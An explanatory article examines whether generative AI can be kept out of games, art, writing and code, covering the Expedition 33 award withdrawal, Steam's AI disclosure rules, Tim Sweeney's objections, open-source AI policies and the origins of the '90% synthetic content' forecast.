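# Can generative AI be kept out of articles, art, video games and code?

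## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Generative AI is software, trained on large collections of existing work, that produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, made it widely popular, and people now use it for most kinds of writing, design and programming. The amount it contributes varies greatly. A novelist may ask a chatbot whether a word is spelled correctly and change nothing. An illustrator may generate a few rough images for ideas and delete them after starting the real drawing. Someone else may type one sentence and publish the resulting video.

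Magazines, game stores, prize juries and the volunteers who maintain open-source software have had to decide which uses of generative AI to accept. Some people in technology and publishing argue that labels, bans and objections are pointless because AI will soon have a part in nearly every published work. Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, has argued this about labels in game stores. Whether they are right depends on facts about use, detection and audiences, and on what "have a part in" means, which is the source of much of the disagreement.

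### Degrees of use

The video game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, lost two awards over a single texture made with AI. In 2022, according to a studio statement that GosuGamers reproduced, some of the team briefly tried the new AI tools to make placeholder textures, surface images used until an artist supplies the final ones. At least one was still in the game at its release in April 2025. Players spotted it within days, and Sandfall soon removed it, calling it a "placeholder texture" in a patch note, PC Gamer reported. In June a co-founder told the Spanish newspaper El País that the studio had used "some AI, but not much". In December the Indie Game Awards, whose organisers do not accept generative AI in games, withdrew its awards for Game of the Year and Debut Game. El País has since amended its article to include the statement that no element of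 the game was made with generative AI.

The co-founder's remark and the amended article can both be true. A work is *AI-touched* if its makers used generative AI at any stage, however little and whether or not the output survives. It is *AI-assisted* if people mainly made it but the finished work contains some AI output or AI editing. The version that players bought in April was AI-assisted because of one texture. The patched version is only AI-touched, and no later patch can change that because the term describes the game's history. The studio was answering a question about the game's files, while the organisers had a rule about how people made it.

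If a reporter covers a council meeting, writes a draft, and has a chatbot shorten it and rewrite the opening, the article is AI-assisted. If the reporter had taken only an outline from the chatbot and then written every sentence, the article would be only AI-touched. Taken literally, "AI-assisted" covers both an article in which a chatbot corrected one comma and one in which it rewrote a third of the text. Readers therefore learn little from a claim about "AI-assisted" work unless they also know how much assistance there was.

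At the far end of the range is *AI-generated* work, meaning that AI produced most or all of it in the form in which it appears. An example is a small program that sorts holiday photographs by date. Its owner describes it in a paragraph to a coding agent (an AI system that plans, writes and tests code over many steps with little supervision), tries the result once and puts it online unchanged. The owner supplied the idea and tried the program, but the agent wrote almost all of the code.

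Every AI-assisted or AI-generated work is also AI-touched, so the AI-touched share of any medium is at least as large as the other two put together. How much larger depends on what counts as part of making a work. Larian, the Belgian studio behind *Baldur's Gate 3*, got into trouble over this in December 2025. Its chief executive, Swen Vincke, had said that its next game, *Divinity*, would contain no AI-generated content. *Larian and Bloomberg clarify statements on AI usage in Divinity development*, published by TheSixthAxis, listed the studio's uses of AI as placeholder text, rough stand-in objects, internal slides, reference pictures for concept artists, and polishing Vincke's emails, because English is his second language. Most people would count the reference pictures as part of making a game, but the emails are harder to classify. If they count, one manager using a chatbot makes a studio's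 whole output AI-touched, and a prediction that nearly all games will be AI-touched comes true almost at once without meaning much.

### Three statements that people run together

The argument against labels and bans combines a prediction that most published works will involve some use of AI with a claim that no venue (any magazine, store, prize or project that chooses what to publish) can keep AI out even if it tries. The conclusion is that labels and objections are therefore pointless. The argument depends heavily on whether that conclusion follows from the prediction and the claim about enforcement.

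In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) went from the prediction to something close to the conclusion within a few paragraphs. Victor Riparbelli, who runs Synthesia, a company that sells AI video, expected the AI-generated share of the internet to approach 95% in the coming years. He wrote that once the novelty fades "no one will care how a video was made", but he made an exception for formats such as news and sports. He also saw some use for labels until audiences adjust, and asked for watermarks that survive editing, cryptographic records of a file's origin, and clear disclosure by platforms.

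The prediction does not imply the enforcement claim. If 95 of every 100 new games were made with some use of AI, a prize could still be given to one of the other five, since a prize needs only a shortlist. Video Games Chronicle's *Clair Obscur* recorded that the Indie Game Awards withdrew the two prizes from *Expedition 33* and gave them to the runners-up, *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*. That was enforcement, but in an easy case, because players had seen the texture on their screens and the studio had confirmed its use of AI. If Sandfall had replaced the texture before release and kept quiet, it would very probably have kept the prizes. The A.V. Club remarked of this case that outsiders can rely only on developers' word and players' scrutiny. The episode shows that a venue can sometimes enforce its rule, but not how many entrants break such a rule unnoticed.

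The enforcement claim could also be true if the prediction were false. If only one short story in a hundred were AI-generated and no editor could tell which, a ban would fail even though such stories were rare.

The argument that labels are "pointless" is stronger than its critics tend to admit, at least for one kind of label. A buyer learns less from a yes-or-no label as the answer becomes easier to guess. In information theory, if a share *p* of works carries the label, the label supplies on average −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information. That is a full bit when half of all works carry it, 0.47 bits at 90%, and 0.08 bits at 99%. A label that means only "AI-touched" would therefore be close to useless if nearly every work were AI-touched.

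The argument does not apply to labels that state what the AI did. Nearly all packaged food contains some salt, and shoppers still read the packet to find out how much. Works made with AI can also vary widely in how much they used it, from a discarded sketch to a whole script. As works made without AI become rarer, a reliable label identifying them becomes more informative to a buyer who wants one. The argument has even less bearing on objections to how AI companies obtained their training material, because a practice can be both common and wrong.

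### What evidence would bear on each

The obvious evidence for the prediction is a count of AI-generated works, which requires a threshold for how much AI use qualifies. Researchers told Axios, in *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, that current tools and definitions do not allow a definitive count. A Google spokesperson said people use AI to so many different degrees that it is hard to classify a given text as AI-generated or not. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and Amazon, called the relation "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy". The marketing firm Graphite, which has counted AI articles on the web, calls an article primarily AI-generated only when detectors attribute more than half of its text to AI writing or AI assistance, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*.

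A count like this cannot settle the prediction. An AI detector is a program that estimates from a finished work whether AI produced it, so it can miss an AI-generated outline that a reporter followed or an AI-generated sketch that an illustrator deleted. If the detector makes few errors, its count is a minimum for the share of works made with any help from AI, and the true share could be far higher. Only the makers know about the rest, so measuring it depends on surveys and voluntary disclosure, and people have reason to stay silent when admitting AI use could lose them a prize. The result also depends on what is counted, since a count of pages gives a thousand spam pages that nobody opens more weight than one newspaper story with a million readers.

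Evidence on enforcement should come from cases where somebody knows whether AI was used in each work. It should show how often undeclared AI work gets past a venue's checks, how often the checks wrongly flag work that a person made, and how much time and money checking takes. A ban can reasonably be said to keep AI out even if a few AI works get through, just as rules against theft are useful even though shops still lose goods to thieves. But a ban that stopped only honest people would have a serious problem. The answer will probably depend on the rule. Checkers can at least examine a finished work for signs that AI generated it. The sceptics' case is strongest against rules that forbid any use of AI, because enforcing those requires drafts, working files or the maker's honesty.

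Whether labels and objections are pointless depends on whether people choose, pay or judge differently when they know AI was used, and whether makers change what they do. After the criticism of Larian, Vincke announced that the studio would stop using generative AI for *Divinity*'s concept art so that "there can be no discussion about the origin of the art", as quoted in Hitmarker's *Larian confirms that it will no longer use generative AI for Divinity*. Complaints therefore changed how a large studio works, but only in part. PC Gamer noted that Larian is still trying AI in other departments, and outsiders cannot check whether it keeps its promise about concept art. *Expedition 33* won nine prizes at The Game Awards, including Game of the Year, according to the Epic Games Store, despite a few AI placeholders. The prizes alone cannot show whether the voters did not mind the placeholders or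 did not know about them.

### Where the 90% forecast came from

The prediction owes much of its authority to the claim that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026. Writers usually attribute this claim to Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol's Innovation Lab published a report on deepfakes on 28 April 2022, according to eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology*.

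Europol worded the claim cautiously in *Facing reality?* (2022), writing that unnamed experts estimate that "as much as 90% of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026". It defined synthetic media as media "generated or manipulated" with AI, and added that most of it is used for gaming, to improve services or to improve quality of life. The footnote for the estimate cites only a book, *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse* (2020), by Nina Schick, an author and adviser on technology and politics, and gives no page number. A reader could easily suppose that the estimate came instead from the more than 80 law enforcement experts who took part in Europol's foresight sessions.

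Schick was passing on other people's estimate, which in her articles and interviews from around that time was mostly about video. She wrote for the accountants' institute ICAEW that some experts expected 90% of online video to be synthetic within five to seven years, and allowed that this might be "an ambitious estimate". UnHerd published an almost identical sentence. In April 2021, she said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris 2021, *#96*) that experts she had spoken to expected up to 90% of audiovisual content to be synthetic by the end of the decade, which she called "a really punchy stat".

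Somewhere between these versions and Europol's, the claim widened from video to all online content. The date may come from adding five to seven years to the book's publication date, which gives 2025 to 2027, and taking the middle year, 2026. Other versions had other dates. Schaefer (2021) interviewed Schick in *The hope and peril of synthetic content* and recalled that one expert in her book had said three to five years.

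Schick did not name the experts in these pieces. In the podcast, though, she praised Synthesia shortly before giving the number, and Riparbelli, its chief executive, recalled in 2025 that five years earlier he had predicted 95% by 2025. He may well have been one of the experts. If so, a forecast that later circulated under Europol's name came partly from a man whose company sells synthetic video. That would not make the forecast wrong, but it is a reason to ask how it was calculated. Neither Europol nor Schick's articles explained the calculation or gave a sample, a baseline or a rate of growth.

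Later retellings removed the hedges. The headline of Harrison's *Experts*, a press account of the Europol report, changed "may be" to "Will Be". In January 2023 Schick told a panel at CES, the technology fair in Las Vegas, that 90% of content might be AI-generated "at least in part" by 2025, according to RightsTech's *CES* (2023). No Film School repeated the forecast without "at least in part", which turned a prediction about content made at least partly with AI into one about AI-generated content. An article from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2026), still cited the Europol report this September.

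The forecast is hard to test because "synthetic" is so broad, even though 2026 is almost over and counts of AI text now exist. Synthesia's *The Future of (Synthetic) Media* (2023) applies the word to anything computers generated fully or partially, including a photograph of a real face with bunny ears from an Instagram filter. By that definition, phone filters alone might account for most of the 90% in photography. If "synthetic" means that AI produced most of the work, the forecast is a much stronger claim, and nobody in its history offered evidence for it.

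### Four positions

People who agree on most of the facts about the spread of AI still disagree about what to do. Some think nobody can keep it out of published work, and that venues should drop labels and bans and judge the work itself. Others also expect wide use, but want makers and sellers to disclose it so that buyers, readers and reviewers can decide for themselves. A third group cares most about consent, and would limit the software to uses agreed to by the creators whose work it learned from. Some editors, prize organisers and software maintainers refuse AI in the venues they run, whatever everyone else does.

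## The case that AI cannot be kept out

In November 2025 Matt Workman, a cinematographer and motion-capture specialist, wrote on X that Steam and all other digital marketplaces should drop the "Made with AI" label. "It doesn't matter any more," he added. Steam is the largest online store for PC games, and its owner, Valve, requires developers to describe on a game's store page how they used generative AI. Tim Sweeney, whose company Epic runs a rival store with no such requirement, replied "Agreed". He argued that the tag is out of place in game stores, because AI will have a part in "nearly all future production", according to Video Games Chronicle's *Epic’s Tim Sweeney says it ‘makes no sense’ for game stores*.

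Sweeney made exceptions for art exhibits, where the tag discloses authorship, and for marketplaces that license digital content, "where buyers need to understand the rights situation". These exceptions narrow his claim considerably, because they imply that a label can be useful however common AI becomes, as long as its reader has a decision to make that depends on how the work was made. A gallery visitor and a studio shopping for a 3D model both have such a decision, but Sweeney claims that someone buying a finished game does not. PC Gamer's *Epic boss Tim Sweeney thinks stores like Steam should stop labelling games* disagreed, arguing that the chance of infringing material in a game is enough on its own to justify a label.

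When another user told Sweeney that customers deserve to know, he asked why stores should not also make developers disclose their brand of shampoo. The joke implies that AI matters as little to developers' work as shampoo does. But earlier that month he had posted that AI raises productivity in some areas "by integer multiples", according to GamesRadar+'s *Epic Games and Fortnite's billionaire boss Tim Sweeney plays devil's advocate*.

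PocketGamer.biz's *Epic CEO Tim Sweeney says AI-made labels on storefronts make no sense* likened Sweeney's view to that of the head of Nexon, the games company that owns the studio behind the shooter *Arc Raiders*. Riparbelli expects much the same for video.

### Programmers who call it a tool

ClickHouse is an open-source database, so its code is public and outsiders can propose changes. Its maintainers tell contributors that they don't have to disclose AI use, because they consider AI "a normal developer's tool", like a keyboard or an operating system. Hora and Robbes (2026) quoted this policy in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* and found three other projects that don't ask for disclosure. One is Goose, an AI coding agent, whose maintainers tell contributors that "it would be odd if you had not" used AI.

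Alexey Milovidov, who created ClickHouse, explained the thinking behind the policy last April in *Agentic coding at ClickHouse* (Milovidov, 2026). A year earlier, bad code from a stranger had made him suspect AI, he wrote, but now it makes him suspect that the contributor forgot to use it. "It was okay to be skeptical in 2025, but skeptics won't survive 2026." Although he is one of the most confident holders of this position, he says in the same article that he doesn't use AI to write texts, because he doesn't like it, and he accepts that one or two engineers in a team might go on working without agents.

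Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system and still has final say over its core, the kernel, took a similar position in July. "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use," he wrote in a message that Willison (2026) reproduced. He said developers who objected could "fork" the project, which means copying the code and running their own version, or leave. The dispute was about Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed kernel changes, according to The Decoder's *Linus Torvalds tells AI critics in the Linux kernel community to fork*.

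But the Linux kernel developers drew a different conclusion from "just a tool" than ClickHouse did. They treat AI like other tools, which includes expecting contributors to say what they used. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* lists a function written by a chatbot alongside the output of Coccinelle, a much older program that rewrites code by pattern, and advises anyone in doubt to "choose transparency".

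ClickHouse is in a small minority on disclosure. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, a 2026 paper by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, classified 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, 48.8% require contributors to disclose it, and only 4.6% say they need not. Among these projects at least, accepting that AI is here to stay has rarely led people to give up on disclosure.

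### Cost and competition

The best argument that AI will spread is economic. Suppose two studios have the same budget for artists' time, half of each game's art is routine, and AI tools halve the time that routine work takes. The studio that uses the tools finishes the same game with a quarter of its art budget left over. It can then cut the price or add more to the game. Its rival has to match that with more human work, accept a less competitive game, or find buyers who care whether AI was used. In 2025 Sweeney predicted that competition would lead studios to make better games "rather than employing fewer people". By 2026, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Epic Games CEO says it’s ‘really irresponsible’ of Steam*, he was saying that studios that avoid AI tools would probably fail against those that use them.

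Milovidov reports that an agent fixed a rare bug in ClickHouse that people had tried and failed to fix three times. After some unsuccessful tries, the agent spent an hour on the problem and changed one line, for less than $30. In January and February, he also submitted 700 changes, written with agents' help, to the project's tests and test machinery. Failures fell from about 200 a day to between 3 and 5 per 10 million tests. Years of earlier efforts to reduce them, including meetings, a dashboard on an office television and weeks set aside for the work, had achieved far less.

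I would not expect such savings everywhere, and neither does he.

ClickHouse runs between 20 and 80 million tests a day, so a wrong change tends to show up quickly, whereas a novelist has no such test for a dull chapter. The $30 also doesn't include the cost of the engineer who had to reject the agent's "false but convincing" theories. Milovidov himself expects a tenfold gain in perceived productivity to produce a smaller gain in the company's results.

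Competition also favours AI only as far as buyers accept it. Sweeney complains that Steam's label makes it much harder for a game to succeed. If he's right, the label partly offsets the higher costs of studios that avoid AI, and removing it would help make his prediction come true. The pressure to use AI is weaker still where nobody competes on price. A magazine that already receives more good stories than it can print, for example, gains little from cheaper ones.

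### AI inside ordinary software

Workman also complained that Steam's definition was so broad that it covered anyone who used Unreal Engine (Epic's software for building games), Google's office programs, Slack, Adobe's products or Microsoft Office, according to GamesRadar+'s *Valve artist says that's "like saying food products shouldn't have their ingredients"*. Freethought Blogs' *On Steam AI disclosures* (2025) went further, noting that Google was using a language model called BERT to interpret searches years before it showed AI summaries. Under a loose enough reading, a rule about content made "with the help of AI tools" would therefore cover a designer who searched Google for a picture of a castle.

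Much of this is a problem of wording. BERT interpreted the query but did not produce the castle, so most people wouldn't call it generative AI. People can also own a program with an AI menu without using the menu. According to *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds*, Valve has since narrowed its rule to marketing material and content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", which excludes Slack and the office software.

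Features that are switched on from the start are harder to deal with. When a word processor suggests the rest of a sentence in grey, a writer can press a key to accept it without thinking of this as using AI. The *AI Usage Policy* of asyncutils, a code library, forbids contributors to have AI write whole submissions, but it concedes that coding assistants are "increasingly enabled by default" and that newcomers will use them "in good faith". An honest contributor can therefore break a strict rule by accident. This concession is stronger evidence than Workman's list because it comes from people who want to restrict AI.

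AI is becoming part of game engines too. Unreal Engine 6 has it built in deeply, and Windows Central observed that the engine will do better the more accepted AI becomes in game development. Sweeney, like Riparbelli, therefore has a commercial interest in his forecast coming true, but he also has some power to bring it about.

Some cases remain difficult however carefully the rule is written. Tom's Hardware's *Epic Games' Tim Sweeney thinks game stores shouldn't bother* (2025) noted that the animators of *Arc Raiders* used AI tools to smooth movements and the transitions between them. Players see the smoothed movements, but people made the original animation.

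### Bought-in parts and hired hands

Few studios make everything in their games. They buy tree models, footstep sounds and brick textures from online marketplaces, and they use code libraries that other people wrote, which often depend on further libraries. Studios don't see how any of these are made.

AI-assisted code can spread widely through the Linux kernel, which runs on Android phones, most web servers and Valve's handheld console. A test version of the kernel released in November 2026 contained numerous AI-assisted fixes, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). Ted Ts'o, a veteran kernel developer, says in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026) that maintainers have used neural networks since 2018 to find bug fixes worth copying into the kernel's long-term versions. He argues that a loosely worded ban on all code ever built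 with AI-assisted tools would force people back to the kernel in Debian 8, a version of Linux from 2015.

Ts'o was criticising people who say "AI slop" without defining AI, and his example supports him. The neural networks in it picked out changes that people had written, so a ban on "AI" might cover them even though they aren't generative.

The supply-chain argument also needs a rule for where the chain stops. A novelist's laptop may soon run on code that an agent partly wrote, but hardly any reader would say the novel was therefore made with AI. A sensible rule is to count the parts that go into the finished product, such as a library inside a game, and ignore the equipment used to make or run it, such as the operating system. Under that rule, the argument remains strong for software and games but barely applies to a poem.

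Sweeney's exception for licensing marketplaces also weakens this part of the case. If marketplaces label AI-made assets so that buyers can judge the rights, a studio can use the same labels to avoid those assets. The studio would have to rely on sellers to be honest, which is a weaker guarantee than making the asset itself, but better than having no information.

Contractors present the same difficulty. Suppose a studio commissions 40 character portraits for a fixed fee. An illustrator who generates half of them finishes sooner and earns the same, and if the portraits look right, nobody else knows. The contract can forbid this and require sketches and layered files, but each requirement takes time, and the contractor has a reason to hide any AI use. Torvalds (2026) made the same point about strangers who send careless AI-written code to the Linux kernel. In a January reply on the kernel's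 mailing list, he wrote that "the AI slop people aren't going to document their patches as such", and that the documentation "is for good actors".

Rules that rely on good faith can still do a lot if most people act in good faith. They are least effective where the work is anonymous, the pay is per piece and the client never sees a draft. AI material can also get in without any dishonesty. The studio behind *Expedition 33* says it left an AI-generated placeholder in the game.

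### Two hundred contributions

A small calculation shows why these routes matter so much for large works. Suppose a game consists of 200 separate contributions (a texture, a piece of music, a code library, a page of dialogue) and each has a 2% chance of involving AI, independently of the others. The chance that a given contribution involves no AI is 0.98, so the chance that none of them does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. The chance that at least one does is

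1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

With 10 contributions, the same calculation gives about 18%. With three, such as those of a short story's author, editor and illustrator, it gives about 6%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the 2%. But any low rate of use per contribution makes AI use somewhere in the work nearly certain if there are enough contributions. A prediction about "nearly every published work" is therefore much more likely to hold for big-budget games than for short stories.

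The independence assumption is doubtful, because a supplier who uses AI for one contribution is more likely to use it for others. Suppose the 200 contributions come from ten suppliers who provide 20 each, and each supplier has a 2% chance of using AI for everything and otherwise doesn't use it at all. Each contribution still has a 2% chance of involving AI, but the chance that any part of the game involves AI drops from 98% to 18%.

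Studios differ from each other too. If half of them keep the rate at zero and the other half have a rate of 4%, the average is still 2%, but only about half of all games contain AI. This matters because a ban is meant to lower the rate, which the calculation takes as given. A strict studio still faces a severe demand, since it would need to get the risk for each part down to about 1 in 3,900 to have a 95% chance of finishing a 200-part game with no AI in it.

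The 98% figure measures only whether a game is AI-touched. On the original assumptions, an average game has four contributions that involve AI and 196 that do not. The figure is the same whether those four are whole songs or corrected commas. So although 98% of the games in this example "use AI", nearly all of them are made mostly without it.

### Electricity, photo editing and computer graphics

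ClickHouse compares AI to a keyboard, one of several comparisons that make AI seem too ordinary to mention. The comparison fits how a careful engineer works with an agent, deciding what to change and checking the result. But Milovidov also likens using an agent to having "a team of 3 to 7 engineers", a comparison he calls half true. Software projects record which engineer wrote a change, but not which keyboard they used.

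Electricity is the comparison that most favors this case. It is used in nearly every kind of production, so shoppers would learn nothing from a label reading "made with electricity", and a bare "made with AI" label would be just as uninformative if AI became equally universal. The comparison fails on content, because a model that drafts a paragraph determines its words, while the current that powers a word processor has no effect on them. Some buyers also care how their electricity was generated. Wind and coal power are indistinguishable at the socket, so European suppliers trade certificates that record the source at the power station. These certificates are an encouraging precedent for people who want to track AI use through paperwork when it can't be detected in the finished product.

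Digital photo editing is a closer match. It once seemed suspect and is now so routine that phones do it before the owner sees the picture, but some rules still restrict it. The World Press Photo contest accepts ordinary adjustments of tone and colour, forbids adding or removing things, and asks for original camera files in its later rounds. Since 2017, French law has required a label on advertising photographs in which a model's figure has been retouched. In both cases the concern shifted from whether a photograph had been edited to how, which supports Sweeney's prediction better than it supports his conclusion.

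Computer graphics are the best precedent for the view that objections fade. *Tron* (1982) got no Oscar nomination for its visual effects, and its director, Steven Lisberger, later said the Academy thought using computers was cheating. *Toy Story* (1995), animated entirely by computer, won a special Oscar. The comparison works well for an artist who directs an AI tool closely and reworks its output, but poorly for someone who types one sentence and publishes the result. Computer animators decide a dragon's shape, weight and movement, while a person who types one sentence leaves nearly all of that to a model trained on other people's work. The Academy also still sorts films by how they were made, and its animated-feature award is open only to films with animation in at least 75% of their running time.

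## The case for disclosure

Many people who expect AI to spread still want *disclosure*, a statement by the maker or seller about the use of AI. Players who object to generated art can then buy another game, and the rest can ignore the statement.

The most common argument for disclosure is that buyers have a right to choose. "Gamers have a right to know how their games are made," said Burgee, the developer of *Erenshor*, in GamesRadar+'s *Steam’s required AI disclosure is the right move*. Taken literally, that right has no limit, which was the point of Sweeney's joke about shampoo. A narrower version holds up better: sellers should reveal a fact if many buyers would choose differently because of it and it is easy to reveal. That excludes the developers' shampoo, since hardly anyone would choose a game by it. Eggs are a good precedent for the narrower rule. An egg from a caged hen looks and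 tastes much like any other, but eggs sold in the European Union carry a printed digit that shows whether the hen lived in a cage, in a barn, outdoors or on an organic farm.

Disclosure also helps people get credit for their own work. If a game's credits name one composer but a music generator produced half the score, players will admire the composer for work that no person did, while a composer who wrote an entire score gets no extra recognition. Sweeney accepts this reasoning for art exhibits. Games also have painters, writers and composers, and it is hard to see why authorship should stop mattering when their work appears in a game.

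News readers also need disclosure because a photograph of a flooded street is evidence that the street flooded, and a generated picture is not. Even Riparbelli made an exception for news.

People who check work before publication would have a practical reason to ask whether AI was used even if the public didn't care. A chatbot can write a fluent paragraph around an invented quotation, or code that calls a function that doesn't exist, and a reviewer who knows that a chatbot was used can look for those faults first. Maintainers of open-source software review contributed code, and many of their AI policies require disclosure.

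These people need different statements. A code reviewer wants details, which don't need to be public, while a news reader wants one fact next to the picture. A game buyer who dislikes the look of generated art has no reason to care about a generated sketch that an artist deleted, but one who objects to how AI companies gathered their training material may care a great deal. No single threshold for disclosure will suit both buyers.

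### From the developer's form to the store page

Steam's rule is the best-known attempt to set a threshold for games. Suppose a small studio makes a detective game. An image generator drew the wallpaper in the suspects' houses, and during play a chatbot writes the suspects' answers to whatever the player asks.

Valve's *Content Survey* explains the questionnaire that the studio has to fill in before Valve will review the game. The first part covers general content and produces age ratings, the second covers mature content, and the third covers generative AI. The wallpaper is *pre-generated*, Valve's term for any content, including art, code and sound, made with the help of AI tools during development. The suspects' answers are *live-generated*, because AI creates them while the game runs.

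The studio promises that the wallpaper, like everything else in the game, contains nothing illegal or infringing and matches the game's marketing. Valve's reviewers then judge the wallpaper as they would judge a human artist's. For the chatbot, the studio must also describe the guardrails that stop it from generating illegal content. This extra requirement makes sense because reviewers can't read answers that the chatbot hasn't written yet. Players can also report illegal live-generated content with a button that Valve has added to the Steam overlay, a menu that opens on top of a running game, according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. Valve does not accept adult-only sexual content that AI generates during play, whatever the guardrails.

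Valve's staff compare the studio's survey answers with the game's files and store page. After approval, the studio can't edit the survey without contacting Steam Support. If an update adds AI-generated voices, the studio has to tell Valve which answer has changed and how a tester can find the new material. Disclosure doesn't excuse a game that breaks Steam's content rules.

Buyers then see much of what the studio wrote, in a section called "AI Generated Content Disclosure". The section is at the bottom of the store page, as Carcasole noted in *New Survey Shows 9/10 Game Workers Disagree With Epic CEO Tim Sweeney*. In 2025, Steam had no filter to exclude games with this notice, but the independent site SteamDB did, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year*.

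The notices vary in quality because developers choose the words. 80 Level's *The number of Steam games featuring gen AI has increased eightfold* criticizes this for letting them turn a simple list into "a word salad". Even big shooters have vague notices. The *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* team disclosed that it uses generative AI for selected elements of the game, and the *Arc Raiders* team that it "may" use AI-powered tools to help create content, according to heise online's *Epic CEO Tim Sweeney considers AI labels pointless*. A buyer can't learn from either notice whether AI drew the main characters or a poster on a back wall. Vagueness may be one reason many people don't read the notices closely. In a 2026 survey of Steam users, 44.7% said they only glance at the section and 10.9% said they never read it, according to WN Hub's *Only 8% of gamers are strictly against AI-generated content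 in Steam games*.

Valve announced the rule in January 2024. GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024) reproduced the text, which already had the two categories and the question about guardrails. Both remain, but Valve narrowed the rule's scope in January 2026. It now acknowledges that many development environments have AI tools built in, and tells developers that "efficiency gains" from them are "not the focus of this section", as quoted in GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*. Valve asks about content that players consume, such as artwork, sound, narrative and translation. It also asks about the store page, so a generated banner counts even if the game contains nothing made with AI.

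The new wording leaves it unclear whether studios must disclose AI-generated code. Valve's definition of pre-generated content names code, and every game ships with it, but players consume it only in the sense that their computers run it. PC Gamer wrote that the change "presumably" exempts coding assistants. On that reading, a studio would have to disclose one generated painting on a tavern wall but not a combat system written entirely by an AI agent.

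On 3 November 2026 Valve told developers that its reviewers check before release whether the survey properly discloses AI use, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). Reviewers can check material they recognise in the game, but they can't see a sketch that the studio deleted two years earlier. This is a good practical reason to leave such sketches out of the rule.

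### The Tomb Raider notice

By early June 2026, players had found an AI notice on the Steam page for Crystal Dynamics' remake of the first *Tomb Raider*. The studio wrote that AI-assisted tools had supported "some early exploration and temporary development content", and that people had "either replaced or refined" any AI-assisted assets. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* describes commenters swearing never to play the game, although they didn't know which tools the studio had used or how much it had used them. A Kotaku writer was disappointed at the thought of "GenAI slop potentially showing up" in the game.

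The studio then told Eurogamer that all finished content would be "human-crafted". If so, it may not have needed the notice, because since January Valve has asked only about material that reaches players or appears in marketing.

Crystal Dynamics' phrase "replaced or refined" covers two cases that Valve's rule treats differently. Suppose an artist generates a picture of a mossy stone door as a stand-in, then deletes it and paints a new one. The door was *replaced*, so the finished game is only AI-touched, and Valve doesn't ask about it. If the artist instead keeps the generated door and repaints the moss and hinges, the door was *refined*. Some AI output has reached the player, so the game is AI-assisted and falls under the rule. A buyer can't tell from the phrase which case describes the game. "Human-crafted" doesn't help much, because a studio could honestly use it for the repainted door.

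Each place to draw the line has a drawback. If developers had to disclose any use at all, a studio that admitted to one discarded AI sketch would look the same as a studio that generated everything. Valve's current rule avoids that problem, but it leads to arguments about how much of a generated door an artist must repaint before it counts as the artist's work. A minimum amount of AI, such as a tenth of the artwork, would require a way to measure how much of the artwork is AI-generated.

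A form with several questions would avoid much of this. To give an invented example, Crystal Dynamics could have answered that it generated concept images with AI but discarded them all, generated some textures but repainted them, and generated no voices. Egg producers solved the same problem by printing one of four digits instead of a yes or a no. A fuller notice might have calmed some of the *Tomb Raider* commenters, but it might also have given others more to be angry about, which is what Sweeney fears.

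### Sweeney's objections and the replies

In November 2025 Sweeney called the label senseless because AI would soon be everywhere. In PC Gamer's *Tim Sweeney on the future of games* (2026), an interview from June, he argued instead that the label does harm, and he called Valve "really irresponsible". He said a developer who wants publicity has to be on Steam, where players can add a game to their wish lists. To be there, he said, the developer has to accept a "Scarlet Letter of AI", and then "there is a hater community trying to kill the game".

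He was most worried about smaller companies. He asked the interviewer to imagine a startup with 100 people competing for the same players as *Fortnite*, which Epic has improved for nine years at a cost of billions of dollars. The startup can't produce as much by hand, so AI tools are "a great equalizer", and if gamers deny them to such companies, "all of those companies will die". This argument is better than critics usually allow. *Fortnite* isn't sold on Steam, as Sweeney himself pointed out, so it can use AI without a Steam label while the startup can't. (Epic could remove that particular advantage by adding a label to its own store.)

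Whether the harm counts against the label depends on who causes it. If people who would have bought the game change their minds after reading the notice, the label has served its purpose, and the studio has lost only sales that depended on keeping them uninformed. The harm serves no purpose if the notice is used to organise a campaign by people who were never going to buy the game. Sweeney is describing this second case. As an example, the interviewer said people were excited about a new *Crazy Taxi* at a Microsoft showcase until they noticed the AI disclosure ten minutes later. But neither that story nor the comments about *Tomb Raider* can show how many of these people would have bought the games.

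In October Sweeney added that Valve was "forcing developers to write a political statement" that a "hate mob" then uses against them (Velasco, 2026, *Epic CEO Tim Sweeney Attacks Valve's Steam AI Disclosures In Heated Rant*). This is his weakest objection. Developers write the notice themselves, and saying that an image generator drew the wallpaper is no more political than listing the languages a game supports. He has also complained that the label associates AI with bad games (GamesRadar+, *Epic Games' Tim Sweeney says Steam's AI disclosure is "unfair to developers"*). If it does, the remedy is for good games to carry the label too, as the popular *Arc Raiders* already does.

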